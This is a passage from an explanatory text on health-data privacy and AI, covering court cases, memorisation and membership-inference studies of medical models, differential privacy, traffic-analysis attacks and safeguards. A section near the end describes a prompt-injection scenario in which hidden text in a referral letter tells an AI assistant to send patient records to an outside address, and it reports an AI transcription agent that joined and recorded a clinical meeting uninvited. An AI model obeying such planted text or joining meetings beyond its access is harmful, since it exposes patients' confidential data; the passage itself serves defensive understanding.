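Marketers tracked individual doctors long before they could track the questions doctors ask. During the pandemic, Digiday, a trade publication, described a partnership between the agency Ogilvy Health and Doceree, a firm that uses physicians' identification codes and logins to target advertisements at them individually. Doceree's data could show whether a doctor had just prescribed a competitor's drug to a patient who was still in the room. PulsePoint (2025), an advertising technology company, receives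 clinicians' names, practice areas and email addresses from its affiliate Medscape, a medical news site.

Vermont tried to restrict an older version of this trade, in pharmacy records. Pharmacies record who wrote each prescription they fill. They sold these records to data-mining firms such as IMS Health, which used data without patients' names to report on each doctor's prescribing habits. Drug companies bought the reports to decide which doctors their sales representatives should visit and what to say. In 2007 Vermont banned pharmacies and insurers from selling this information, or letting others use it, for marketing unless the doctor consented. Drug companies also needed the doctor's consent to use it for marketing. Researchers, insurers and the state could still use it for other purposes.

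IMS Health and other companies sued, and in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) the US Supreme Court struck down Vermont's law by six votes to three. Justice Anthony Kennedy reasoned that the law singled out one kind of speech, marketing, and one kind of speaker, drug companies, which violated the First Amendment unless the state had a strong enough justification. Vermont said the law protected doctors' confidentiality, but almost anyone except a marketer could still get the data. Vermont also hoped to reduce spending on expensive new drugs, but Kennedy wrote that a state may not do this by keeping persuasive information from doctors. Justice Stephen Breyer dissented, viewing the law as an ordinary commercial regulation with a modest effect on speech.

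A state law that banned vendors from using clinicians' queries for drug marketing but allowed every other use would closely resemble Vermont's and would probably fail. But Kennedy wrote that a law allowing disclosure in only a few narrow, well-justified circumstances would have been quite a different case, citing HIPAA as an example. A state could therefore try a general duty of confidentiality for clinicians' queries, with short exceptions for safety and research. Its argument would be stronger than Vermont's because prescription records had already spread widely, whereas one company usually holds a query log.

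Kennedy also observed that doctors can refuse sales visits. A physician using a free AI tool can avoid its advertisements only by giving up the tool. The ruling may prevent a legislature from banning the use of queries for marketing, but a hospital can still sign a contract in which the vendor promises not to use them that way.

### The Royal Free and DeepMind

Most people would object to advertising based on a patient's illness, but they are more divided about using patient data for a product that could save lives, such as the one the Royal Free hospital trust in London wanted from DeepMind, Google's AI company.

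In 2015 the trust agreed to give DeepMind identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients, covering five years of history. The records included details such as HIV status, drug overdoses and abortions. DeepMind was building Streams, a phone app that warns doctors when a blood test suggests acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that can kill. The app used a standard NHS formula and no AI. The public learned how much data was involved only when *New Scientist* reported it in spring 2016.

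The trust argued that this was *direct care*, the treatment of individual patients, for which British hospitals can rely on implied consent. The argument had some force. The formula recognises kidney injury by comparing a new blood result with the patient's earlier ones. Because nobody can predict who will arrive in the emergency department tomorrow, the app needs to hold patients' earlier results in advance.

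But most of the 1.6 million people would never trigger an alert, and DeepMind first used the records to test whether the app was safe. Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, told the trust in a February 2017 letter that implied consent was the wrong legal basis because testing the app was not treating patients. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, concluded that the trust had broken the Data Protection Act because patients would not reasonably have expected this use and the trust had not shown that testing needed so many records. The finding was against the trust because it was the data controller and DeepMind was its processor.

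The regulator did not fine the trust and let it keep using Streams, but required it to find a proper legal basis, assess the effects on privacy and commission an audit. In 2019 Alistair Connell and colleagues reported that staff recognised kidney injury more reliably with the app, but that patients' recovery did not clearly improve. Google retired the app in 2021.

Andrew Prismall, a patient, then sued Google and DeepMind for misuse of private information on behalf of all 1.6 million people. English procedure allows one person to represent others only if they all have the same interest in the claim. His lawyers therefore could not rely on anyone's particular circumstances and had to base the claim on the minimum harm that every member had suffered. The High Court threw out the case in 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld the decision in *Prismall v Google* in December 2024. Some records held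 only trivial details of a visit, and some patients had talked publicly about their treatment, so the court could not assume that every member had a viable claim.

The judges did not decide that the transfer was lawful. But their reasoning makes a group claim over AI queries look even less promising, because some queries reveal a psychiatric illness and others reveal almost nothing. If a vendor misused a million patients' queries, each patient in England would probably have to sue alone for a small sum, so in practice regulators would have to act.

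The distinction between treating and testing also applies to queries. The physician is treating the firefighter when she asks about his dose, but the vendor is testing when it reruns her question to check a new version of its software, even though later patients may benefit.

### Foresight

The Foresight researchers avoided most of the Royal Free's mistakes. Foresight is an AI model from King's College London and University College London that predicts the next event in a patient's medical history, much as a language model predicts the next word. The researchers announced in May 2025 that they were training it on de-identified records of about 57 million people in England. The records stayed inside a secure NHS computing environment.

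The British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners objected anyway. GP practices had supplied some of the data during the pandemic for Covid-19 research, and the two bodies said that nobody had told them about this use. NHS England paused the work in June 2025 while it reviewed the matter. It isn't clear whether training has resumed.

The disagreement was about what the data could be used for. The project's defenders could say that it was studying the effects of Covid-19, which extend to almost every part of medicine. But a model that learns to predict heart attacks, cancers and psychiatric admissions has obvious uses beyond the pandemic. Removing names did not resolve the doctors' objection, because they had agreed to share the data for a particular purpose. Hospitals could face the same objection from their own staff if they collected queries to investigate errors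 and later trained a model on them.

### Whether patients owe their data to medicine

Ruth Faden, Nancy Kass and colleagues, including Tom Beauchamp, argued in the *Hastings Center Report* in 2013 that patients have a duty to contribute to medical knowledge. They were defending the *learning health system*, in which hospitals routinely study the care they give and use the results to improve it.

Some ethicists argue that patients, like clinicians and hospitals, have some obligation to take part in medical learning. Medical ethics regulates research strictly and ordinary care lightly, as if only research were risky. But patients run avoidable risks in ordinary care too, because doctors choose between many treatments that nobody has properly compared. Everyone who sees a doctor also benefits from what medicine learned from earlier patients, and these ethicists consider it unfair to take that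 benefit and refuse to contribute. In their view, the obligation covers only studies that respect patients' rights and avoid adding risks and burdens, and a trial of a new drug would still need consent.

One objection is that even if patients have a duty to share their data, nobody is entitled to take it without their consent. A rich man may have a duty to support a charity, but the charity may not take money from his bank account without his permission. The rights-based argument for medical confidentiality supports this objection. Patients also did not choose to be ill, so they never joined a common project as people join a club.

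Defenders can reply that some duties, such as paying taxes, are enforceable. But governments collect taxes under laws that voters can change and spend the money on public services. The comparison with taxes might justify letting a public health service study records under published rules. It is much weaker for a private vendor that keeps the queries as a trade asset and reports to its investors.

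Requiring consent from every patient can also bias research. When a Canadian stroke registry required individual consent, only 39% of eligible patients took part in its first phase and 51% in its second, Jack Tu and colleagues reported in 2004. Of the patients who enrolled, 6.9% died in hospital, compared with 21.7% of those who did not enroll. Many of the sickest patients could not consent, so a study of only the enrolled patients would have made strokes look far less deadly than they are. An opt-out system would reduce this problem, but it is fair only if people know about it.

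The learning argument gives good support to research whose results anyone can read, and to correcting dangerous errors. It gives some support to training if the hospitals whose patients' data trained the model get to use the improved version. It doesn't support advertising, which adds nothing to medical knowledge. Clinicians seem to have a stronger duty than patients to contribute to learning, because improving care is part of their job. That duty covers having their questions studied in aggregate, but not having individual profiles of them sold.

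Few people have the firefighter's disease, and very few of them will take lithium. A record of how his dose worked out would therefore be unusually useful to the next doctor with the same question, but also unusually easy to trace to him. The practical case against requiring consent is weak here, because researchers who need only a handful of patients can ask each of them.

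## What a trained model can reveal about patients

Vendors' promises not to train on PHI may not cover the emergency physician's question about lithium. If a model were trained on that question, the firefighter would want to know whether anyone could extract his details from the model. Researchers have tried to extract such details from models trained on real patient records, and the results varied widely between models.

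### How a record gets into a model

A language model consists of millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its *parameters*. During training, software feeds it a passage, compares its prediction for each next word with the word that follows, and adjusts the parameters to make that word a little more likely next time. Thousands of notes mention lithium and kidney function together, so the parameters come to reflect that connection without depending on any one patient. But no general pattern predicts that a particular firefighter has a particular rare disease, so the model can get better at predicting it only by storing something specific to him.

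*Memorisation* is a trained model's ability to reproduce particular items from its training data. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, sorted what medical models had memorised into beneficial material such as clinical guidelines, uninformative material such as disclaimers, and harmful material such as patients' details. Later training doesn't reliably remove any of it. The models retained up to 87% of what they had memorised from medical text after further training for new tasks.

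Clinical notes are especially easy for a model to memorise because doctors often copy an old note into a new one. The same description of a patient can appear a dozen times in the training data, and a model is generally more likely to memorise a passage that is repeated.

### When a leak harms the patient

*Membership inference* means working out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. It usually relies on the model being slightly more confident about text it was trained on. *Attribute disclosure* means learning a fact about a particular person, such as a diagnosis.

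Attribute disclosure harms the patient directly. If a fire chief learns from a model that a firefighter has bipolar disorder, it hardly matters whether the model copied or paraphrased his chart. Membership disclosure, which reveals that a patient's record was in the training data, does harm only when that fact is itself sensitive. If a hospital trained the model on all its patients, membership shows only that he was once a patient there, though he may not have wanted even that known. If an addiction clinic trained the model on its patients, membership in effect reveals his diagnosis.

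*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) adds that an attacker learns nothing new from a patient's membership in a data set that includes everyone in a population. If the data set includes only a sample, the patient keeps some deniability, because a record that seems to fit him may belong to someone else.

A model may also guess a diagnosis correctly without leaking anything. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough, for whom a good model should suggest tuberculosis. But if the patient has only high blood pressure and a sore knee, and the model suggests tuberculosis because that person's training record mentioned it, the model has leaked the record. To distinguish a leak from a sound inference, researchers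 have to run the same test on similar patients whose records were not in the training data.

### What an appointment reminder can unlock

Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, ran that comparison in June. They further trained an open model with 9 billion parameters on 378,035 notes from 26,948 patients of small family practices across the United States, with names and dates left in. Then they asked it to write notes about particular patients, varying how much information they gave it about each, and checked whether the notes revealed any of six sensitive diagnoses.

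The scores below are averages over the six diagnoses. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 means the model always ranked patients with the diagnosis above patients without it. The last column shows how much better the model did on patients in its training data than on matched patients outside it.

| What the attacker already knows | Score | Gain from training on the patient |
|---|---|---|
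| Age, sex, job, marital status, number of children | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| The same, plus the name | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| The same, plus some of the patient's medicines | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Name, date of birth, last visit date, clinician's name and practice location | 0.74 | 0.22 |

The last row lists roughly the facts in an appointment reminder, so billing staff or an estranged spouse might have them. With those five facts, the score reached 0.91 for abortion, 0.82 for HIV and 0.78 for bipolar disorder. Nearly 96% of the generated notes contained passages copied from the patient's own records, on average from 2.8 different notes. So an attacker who knew about one visit could get text from other visits.

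Much of the text the model copied was harmless. About 36% of it was boilerplate, such as lists of symptoms a patient did not have, and 45% of the copied passages also appeared in other patients' records. Counting every copied word as a leak would therefore exaggerate the harm. But of the passages that were both revealing and unique to one patient, more than a third appeared in several of that patient's notes, which suggests that the practice of copying old notes into new ones made the harmful leaks worse.

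When the model attributed bipolar disorder to a patient based on the reminder, it was right every time. For abortion, it was right 98% of the time. Those figures overstate an attacker's likely accuracy, because about half the test patients had each diagnosis, while under 8% of the patients in the training data had a recorded abortion. With the same error rate, the model would be right about 80% of the time when it attributed an abortion to someone in that whole group. The figures also cover only the notes in which the model mentioned the diagnosis, about a third of them for abortion.

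Ronaghi and colleagues deliberately chose conditions that made leakage more likely. They trained the model only on patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis, kept the identifiers in the data, and tested it without the later training that teaches a chatbot to refuse requests. Their result shows that serious leakage can happen, but it is not an estimate of the usual rate.

### Why other studies found less

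Two studies of models trained on coded records, which list diagnoses, drugs and test results instead of describing them in sentences, found much weaker leaks. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues tested a model trained on de-identified American hospital data. An attacker who knew only a patient's age or other basic facts did little better than chance. When the model was given the first 50 codes in the patient's record, its score for predicting a mental health diagnosis rose from 0.60 to 0.72, and its scores for infectious disease and substance abuse rose similarly.

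Someone who has 50 codes from a patient's chart already has a good part of the chart. The rise in accuracy with more codes could also reflect ordinary medical inference, since any competent model predicts better with more history. One test patient had a very low count of a type of immune cell, and the model predicted HIV, as a doctor might. In another case, the model repeatedly predicted alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old from little more than a history of falls, which is harder to attribute to medical inference. The researchers then changed the age in such prompts to test whether the predictions depended on the exact person. In the examples they describe, people of similar ages got similar predictions. Membership inference also failed to distinguish patients in the training data from others.

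In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) used the same hospital data in November. As a control, they added a random label, A or B, to the end of each of 228,508 patients' records. Nothing else in the record predicts the label, so a model that recovers it must have memorised it. The model scored 0.549 on training patients and 0.500 on others, a real but tiny effect. A model deliberately overtrained on 1,000 patients scored 1.000, which shows that the test can detect heavy memorisation.

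Researchers tried to extract depression diagnoses from a trained model by giving it just enough of each record to single out the patient. The model produced the diagnosis in 16.4% of attempts for training patients who had depression and in 16.8% for similar patients who were not in the training data. A patient's presence in the training data would therefore not have helped an attacker.

Model size relative to training data probably explains part of the gap between these results and the June study. The November model had 49.5 million parameters for 290 million items of training data, or about one parameter for every six items. The model trained on family-practice notes had about nine parameters for every word or piece of a word. Its training data also included names and dates that could be linked to the facts. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time on the same patients, so it isn't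 clear which matters most.

Membership inference has been weak against text models too. In *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025) tested Llemr, a model that answers questions about patient records, with 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from its training data and 10,000 from outside it. The attacker needed the pair itself, or a close paraphrase, and access to the probabilities the model assigned to each word. The basic attack scored 0.539, and paraphrasing the pairs barely changed the score.

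At a threshold that wrongly flagged only 1% of question-and-answer pairs from outside the training data, the attack caught 1.46% of the training pairs. If half of all pairs came from training, a flagged pair would have about a 59% chance of being one of them, slightly better than the 50% expected by chance. Someone who already has a question and answer about a patient would therefore gain little from the attack.

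Attackers who already have part of a note can extract more from a model. Li and colleagues trained a model on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale's hospital system, then prompted it with the openings of notes, and it regenerated 3,192 items of PHI. Of 200 outputs they read, 98 contained other sensitive details, such as family relationships and treatments, that HIPAA's list of identifiers doesn't cover. This would matter most when part of a record has already leaked and the model can supply the rest.

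Szep and colleagues tested whether models trained on German hospital documents would reveal the names in them. The models were trained to draft follow-up plans or extract facts about tumours, and neither task required them to output names. The attacker had the text just before each name, about 50 words or word pieces. On the discharge summaries, a small model produced one correct name, the same number as before training. When the attacker also had the first letter, the model gave 91 correct answers after training and 25 before, but it recovered 15 distinct names in both cases. Many of the correct answers were presumably common names that any German-language model might guess.

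None of these studies trained on clinicians' queries. The firefighter's details appear in one short question that doesn't name him, so they should be harder to extract than a chart that repeats his history for years. But models have sometimes memorised text they saw only once, and they can't predict an unusual combination of facts from general patterns. Stealing the log would still be easier than extracting his details from the model. Tonekaboni and colleagues similarly note in an August 2026 paper that, for hospitals, ordinary breaches often give a simpler route to patient information.

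### Whether the model is itself personal data

If a model contains a patient's details, European data protection law may apply to the model as well as to the records used to train it. The vendor would then need a legal basis to keep or share the model, and the patient could ask for their data to be erased. Vendors would rather treat their models as anonymous, which would free the vendors from these requirements.

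Ireland's regulator asked the EDPB to settle the matter, and the board answered in December 2024. In the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the board rejects the idea that models trained on personal data are always anonymous. Regulators must decide case by case. To count as anonymous, a model has to pass two tests, taking into account all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use:

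- The likelihood that someone could extract training subjects' personal data directly from the model must be insignificant.
- The likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, on purpose or by accident, must also be insignificant.

Both tests apply to every person in the data, so protecting patients well on average isn't enough. A model could protect 99.9% of patients and still fail because it doesn't protect one man with a rare disease.

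Hamburg's data protection commissioner had argued the opposite a few months earlier, reasoning that a language model stores statistical relationships between fragments of words and holds no record of anybody, so only its inputs and outputs can be personal data. The board replied in effect that information can relate to a person even when it is encoded in a form that hides the connection, if someone can extract it. That seems the better argument, since a compressed file of patient records isn't anonymous just because the names are unreadable until a program unpacks it. Hamburg's view fits a model from which nobody can recover anything, but the board's test would also treat that model as anonymous.

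A company can't show that its model is anonymous just by running a few attacks that fail. The board treats a failed attack as evidence that the model resists that attack only. It also expects documentation, including the ratio of training data to model parameters. If the documents don't support the claim of anonymity, the regulator can find that the company has failed in its duty to show compliance. The board tells regulators to look harder at a model released to the public than at one that only employees can use.

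Whether a trained model still contains personal data also affects what happens if a vendor trained it on patients' queries without a legal basis. If it does, the unlawful training may make later use of the model unlawful too, and a hospital should check where the training data came from before adopting it. If the vendor can show that the model is anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to running it, though regulators can still act over the training. This gives vendors a reason to make their models anonymous, but it also lets them keep benefiting from data they should never have used.

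The US has no comparable opinion, and Tonekaboni and colleagues consider it uncertain how HIPAA's rule on actual knowledge applies to a model's output. Their main criticism of both US and European law is that it sorts information into categories, while the risk depends on how much an attacker must already know and how much the model then reveals.

The paper describes two hypothetical leaks, neither caused by an attack. In the first, a tool that generates brain scans responds to a generic request with a near-copy of one real patient's scan, with no name attached. In the second, a note-writing assistant inserts another patient's name and telephone number into the chart a doctor is working on. The second leak is far worse for the patient, but the law may treat the two much alike once both count as protected information. The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to manage risks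 but sets no limit on memorisation. The paper recommends stricter testing and access controls for models that reveal sensitive facts to people who start with little information.

### Cleaning the records before training

The easiest defence is to remove duplicates, so that each passage appears only once in the training data. This works less well than developers used to assume, because altered copies of a passage also add to memorisation. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, planted artificial passages and altered copies of them in the training data of four small models. A copy with a tenth of its words or word pieces replaced contributed 60% to 65% as much to memorisation as an exact copy.

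Standard software looks for exact repeats, so it misses the near-copies that fill clinical notes when a doctor brings yesterday's note forward and changes only a dose and a date. Software could search for near-copies too, but removing them could delete the small changes, which are often the clinically important part. Repetition also isn't the only reason a model reproduces patients' names. In the German hospital data, how often a name appeared explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the model produced it.

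Removing identifiers from notes before training takes away the details an attacker would use to ask about a particular person. In the June study, leakage rose sharply when the attacker supplied a name, a date of birth, a visit date, a clinician and a place, most of which Safe Harbor would remove. If the notes had contained none of them, the attacker's appointment reminder would have matched nothing. However, a job and a rare disease could still identify a patient. Ronaghi and colleagues leave testing on de-identified notes to future work.

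### Training at each hospital

*Federated learning* trains a model without collecting the records in one place. A coordinator sends each hospital a copy of the model, and each hospital trains it on its own patients and returns only the changes to the parameters. The coordinator averages the changes, usually weighting them by each hospital's number of patients, and sends out the updated model for another round. With this weighting, if three hospitals train on 10,000, 20,000 and 70,000 patients, their changes count for 10%, 20% and 70% of the average.

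Federated learning can produce better models than any one hospital could train. Ittai Dayan and colleagues reported in 2021 that 20 institutions had used it to predict how much oxygen Covid-19 patients would need. Across the sites, the shared model scored on average 16% better than models trained at a single site.

Federated learning protects a patient from a breach of a central database, since there isn't one. It gives much less protection against the finished model, which has still learned from the patient's record and could memorise it as any other model could. The model updates that hospitals send can also leak information. Luca Melis and colleagues showed in 2019 that a participant could use these updates to infer facts about other participants' data. Encryption that reveals only the combined total to the coordinator helps with this leak, but memorisation needs a different remedy.

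### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* limits how much any one record can affect the finished model. Take two sets of training data, D and D′, that are identical except that one includes the firefighter's record and the other doesn't. Call the training procedure M, and let S be any collection of models that it might produce. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such pair and every S,

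Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) is the *privacy budget*. A smaller budget means stronger protection. δ (delta) is a small allowance, often one in 100,000 or less, for rare cases in which the limit fails. If δ is zero, including a patient's record can make any outcome at most e^ε times as likely.

Differential privacy limits how sure an attacker can become that a patient's record was used to train a model. Seeing the model can multiply her odds by at most e^ε, where ε is the privacy budget. If she starts at even odds, her certainty can rise to at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε), which is 73% at ε = 1 and 99.97% at ε = 8. If she starts out thinking there is only one chance in 1,000, the same budgets leave her much less sure.

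| ε | Highest certainty from even odds | Highest certainty from 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 5% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 29% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 75% |

Developers usually achieve this by changing the training procedure:

1. For each record, the software calculates how that record alone would change the parameters.
2. It shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed size, so an unusual patient can't pull the model further than anyone else.
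3. It adds up the changes from a batch of records and mixes in random noise large enough to hide any one of them.
4. It updates the model and keeps a running total of the privacy budget spent.

A privacy budget means little unless the developer says what counts as one record. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports that VaultGemma, a language model Google trained with differential privacy, protects blocks of 1,024 words or word pieces, while the paper's own experiments protect whole documents. One patient may have many blocks or documents. The family-practice patients in the June study averaged 14 notes each. If a developer promised ε = 1 for each note, the promise for a patient with 14 notes would weaken to ε = 14, which puts practically no limit on an attacker's certainty. Hospitals should therefore ask for the budget per patient.

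The limit describes a worst case, in which the attacker may know every other record in the data. Real attacks are far less successful. In *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models*, Dufour and Duncan (2025) trained models at ε = 4 and ε = 6, where the formula allows an attacker to be nearly certain whether a patient's record was in the training data. They found that membership inference did no better than guessing. A budget of 6 may protect patients well in practice, but the mathematics alone doesn't guarantee it.

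Private training can greatly reduce accuracy. Dufour and Duncan compared ways to privately train models that assign diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries. The best method, which uses a privately trained model to train a second one, recovered at most 63% of the performance of a model trained without privacy protection. It outperformed both the standard procedure above and training on artificial records from a privately trained model.

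The cost depends heavily on the task and the amount of data, as the German hospital study found at ε = 6.

| Task | Training documents | Before hospital training | Ordinary training | Private training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting facts from tumour reports | 2,553 | 0.29 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| Drafting follow-up plans | 26,306 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The tasks use different scores, so results can be compared only within a row. Privacy protection removed more than half of the tumour model's gain from training and about 8% of the follow-up model's. When there are few training documents, the noise needed to hide any one of them also obscures much of what the others have in common, which is a problem for rare diseases. On the tumour reports, privacy protection also had almost no measurable benefit, because the model trained without it leaked no more names than the model had produced before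 training.

Szep and colleagues got a different result with a larger model of 8 billion parameters. Given the first letter of each name, the ordinary version produced 48 correct names from the discharge summaries and the private version produced 50. The untrained model had produced 83, so many of these were probably lucky guesses. A method that needs less computation, training a finished model to prefer answers with the names masked, cut the number to 3 with a modest loss in the quality of the plans. Tonekaboni and colleagues warn that safety training of this kind can block known ways of extracting information while leaving it in the parameters. Masking may be good enough for a model that stays on a hospital's own servers, but anyone who can download a model can train it again and undo the masking.

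## Protecting queries while they are processed

There are easier ways to learn what the emergency physician asked about the firefighter than extracting it from a trained model. Her question is stored on her phone, sent over a network, stored again on the vendor's disks and processed in the memory of a machine that often belongs to a third company. A safeguard at one of these stages usually doesn't protect the question at the next.

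### The phone and the login

The first risk is that someone else picks up a clinician's phone. OpenAI makes hospitals responsible for securing the devices their staff use, and warns that the ChatGPT app or browser session may store some data on them, such as edits to a message in progress. A detail the clinician deleted before sending a question could remain on the phone. OpenAI advises hospitals to encrypt any device where stored PHI needs protection. Encryption protects the data if a locked phone is stolen, but not if someone finds the phone unlocked.

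Hospitals restrict access to their AI tools through logins and *role-based access*, which gives each job only the functions it needs. These controls keep outsiders out but do much less to stop staff from misusing valid accounts. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario (2024) described a hospital physician who opened more than 3,900 patients' charts without authorisation. An AI assistant connected to the chart could make such snooping quicker, because it can read and summarise in seconds any record the user may open. Audit logs help hospitals detect snooping, but usually after the harm is done.

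Colleagues can also see a query if its author shares it. OpenAI advises hospitals to allow sharing across a workspace only if everyone in it is allowed to see any PHI in the shared chats.

### Redacting the question before it leaves

A hospital can route queries through its own server, which removes identifiers before the text goes to the vendor. Such a gateway typically works like this:

1. The software finds names, dates and record numbers in the query.
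2. It replaces each one with a placeholder, such as "Patient A", and keeps a list of the replacements.
3. It sends the altered query to the vendor.
4. When the answer comes back, it puts the original details in again.

The clinician reads a normal answer, while the vendor, its cloud host and any outside service see placeholders instead of identifiers. But the software will miss some identifiers, and it would pass on the firefighter's job and disease. The gateway also can't protect a question the physician sends from her own phone on a mobile network, because that question never passes through it.

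### What encrypted traffic gives away

Encryption in transit usually relies on TLS, the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser. TLS stops someone on the same Wi-Fi network from reading the question, but the amount and timing of the data can still reveal the subject. Language models generate answers piece by piece, and most chat tools send each piece as soon as it is ready. Because TLS does not hide the length of each piece, the answer produces a recognisable sequence of sizes and pauses.

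In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an eavesdropper could identify the topic of an encrypted AI conversation from packet sizes and timing alone. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, mixed them with 11,716 unrelated questions, and sent them all to 28 commercial models. They then trained software to pick out the money-laundering conversations from the recorded traffic. On a scale where 100% means ranking every money-laundering conversation above every other one, the best version of the software scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models.

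They also projected that, if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned the target topic, the software could catch a fifth of the target conversations for 17 models with no false alarms. This projection is shaky, as the researchers partly acknowledge. Having no false alarms in at most 11,716 unrelated questions is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of about one in 3,900. At that rate, 10,000 ordinary conversations would produce two or three false alarms, and the software would have a one-in-five chance of catching the one real target, so only about 7% of alarms would be correct.

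The test also compared questions on one topic with general questions. It is probably harder to tell a question about lithium from one about another drug on a site where every question is medical. An observer outside a large hospital would usually learn only that somebody there had asked, but could more easily identify a doctor working alone in a small town.

Microsoft reports that OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and Microsoft itself have deployed protections. OpenAI and Microsoft add a random amount of meaningless text to each piece of the answer, which obscures its size. In McDonald and Bar Or's test, this lowered the attack's score for one model from 97.5% to 92.9%. In the main experiment, they projected that even for a model on which the attack scored 93.4%, only 2.3% of alarms would be right if the software tried to catch one in ten target conversations. Microsoft no longer considers the attack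 a practical risk on its own service.

The researchers tested two other fixes on a model on which they worked poorly. Sending five pieces at a time lowered the attack's score from 98.2% to 94.8%, although it worked much better on most other models. Adding decoy packets lowered the score from 98.1% to 93.3% and typically doubled or tripled the traffic. Some providers declined to make changes or never replied. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reported no indication that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory. A hospital that is still concerned can have its tool deliver each answer all at once, which hides the sequence but makes clinicians wait.

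### On the vendor's servers

OpenEvidence uses AES-256 for encryption at rest, which protects stored copies. Nobody can practically break this standard method by guessing keys, but an attacker who steals an engineer's login may get the text already decrypted.

If the hospital manages its own keys, it can withdraw them when a contract ends or the vendor suffers a breach, which should make the stored copies unreadable. Managing the keys does not stop the vendor from reading text while the service is running.

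A vendor protects queries from its own staff mainly through rules and records. OpenEvidence lists background checks or their equivalent, confidentiality agreements for new employees, independent approval of system changes, and a yearly *penetration test*, in which outsiders try to break in. It also lists SOC 2 Type 2, an outside auditor's report on whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. A hospital should read that report, since a list of controls doesn't show how often staff open customers' conversations. Zero data retention further reduces the risk of exposure because it leaves little for staff or thieves to open.

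Clinicians can bypass these controls by accident. OpenAI forbids hospitals to put PHI in support requests, including in screenshots. If the physician gets an odd answer about lithium and reports it as a safety problem with a screenshot that contains PHI, she breaks that rule.

### Features that pass the text on

A chat tool may also send part of a query to other companies. OpenAI's guide for hospitals lists features that can do this and recommends turning them off when using ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu without the special workspace for regulated data.

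| Feature | Where the text may go |
|---|---|
| Web search and deep research | Outside search companies |
| Connected apps | The company that runs each app |
| Custom chatbots that other people built | Services that those chatbots use |
| Code that runs inside a document | Any website the code contacts |
| Connections to apps on a Mac, and Apple Intelligence | Software outside the hospital's workspace, or other companies |

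OpenAI also recommends disabling the memory feature, which it had not evaluated for HIPAA. Memory can mix patients up even if it sends nothing outside the company. A detail about the firefighter could influence an answer about the next man on lithium, or appear on the screen while the physician shows a colleague something else.

OpenAI's terms make the hospital solely liable for a breach that happens because it failed to disable one of the listed features. But with all of them turned off, the tool can't search the web and may miss a drug warning from last week. ChatGPT for Healthcare avoids this trade-off by using OpenAI's own search index.

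### Instructions hidden in a document

A connected assistant can also disclose patient data because of something it reads. A language model receives both the user's request and any documents as text, and it has no fully reliable way to distinguish the user's instructions from those someone else wrote into a document. Security researchers call attacks that exploit this *prompt injection*.

Suppose a referral letter contains white text on a white background, instructing any AI that reads it to look up the patient's other records and send them to a web address. The physician asks her AI assistant to summarise the letter. If the attack works, she gets an ordinary summary, and the assistant sends the records out of the hospital under her login. Encryption would not stop this, because the assistant has permission to read everything it sends.

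The attack works only if the assistant can access private records, reads text that an outsider wrote, and can send data out. Removing any one of these conditions stops the leak. The assistant needs charts to be useful, and hospitals have to read outside letters, so the ability to send data out is the easiest to remove. A hospital can limit the addresses that the assistant may contact and require the clinician to approve anything it sends. Filters that look for suspicious instructions also help, but an attacker can keep rewording an instruction until it gets through.

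OpenAI's Epic plugin is read-only, so a hidden instruction could not use it to change the firefighter's prescription, but it could still cause a leak, which requires only read access.

### The uninvited note-taker

A 2024 privacy breach at an Ontario hospital involved no attack. A former physician's Otter.ai account recorded a meeting of liver specialists. *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), a letter to the hospital from the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, explains that the tool joined without notice and that staff discovered the recording only when a summary arrived by email.

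The hospital cancelled the tool's invitation and asked the former physician to have Otter.ai delete the recording. He confirmed that he had removed hospital material from his own accounts but did not respond to the request about Otter.ai. The commissioner's office told the hospital that it should have contacted Otter.ai directly. Five of the seven patients received letters on 17 December, twelve weeks after the meeting. The other two had died, and one of them had no known estate trustee, so the hospital placed the letter in that patient's electronic record.

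The hospital then blocked Otter.ai and DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, on its network. The block stops staff from using them on site but would not have prevented this recording, because the tool joined through an outside account with a valid link. The regulator recommended a virtual lobby, where the host must admit each participant, and an audit of whether departing staff lose their access, including to calendar invitations. A lobby depends on the host's attention. As the law professor Teresa Scassa writes in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach*, the physician had stopped attending the rounds but his AI agent attended, and a busy host might have admitted a familiar name.

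### Sealing the machine that does the work

While a model processes a query, the readable text sits in a computer's memory. If the vendor rents that computer, the cloud company's administrators could in principle copy the text. *Confidential computing* is a hardware feature that prevents this by encrypting the memory a customer's software uses. The key stays inside the processor, so the host's system can read only scrambled data. Recent Nvidia chips extend this protection to the graphics processors that run language models.

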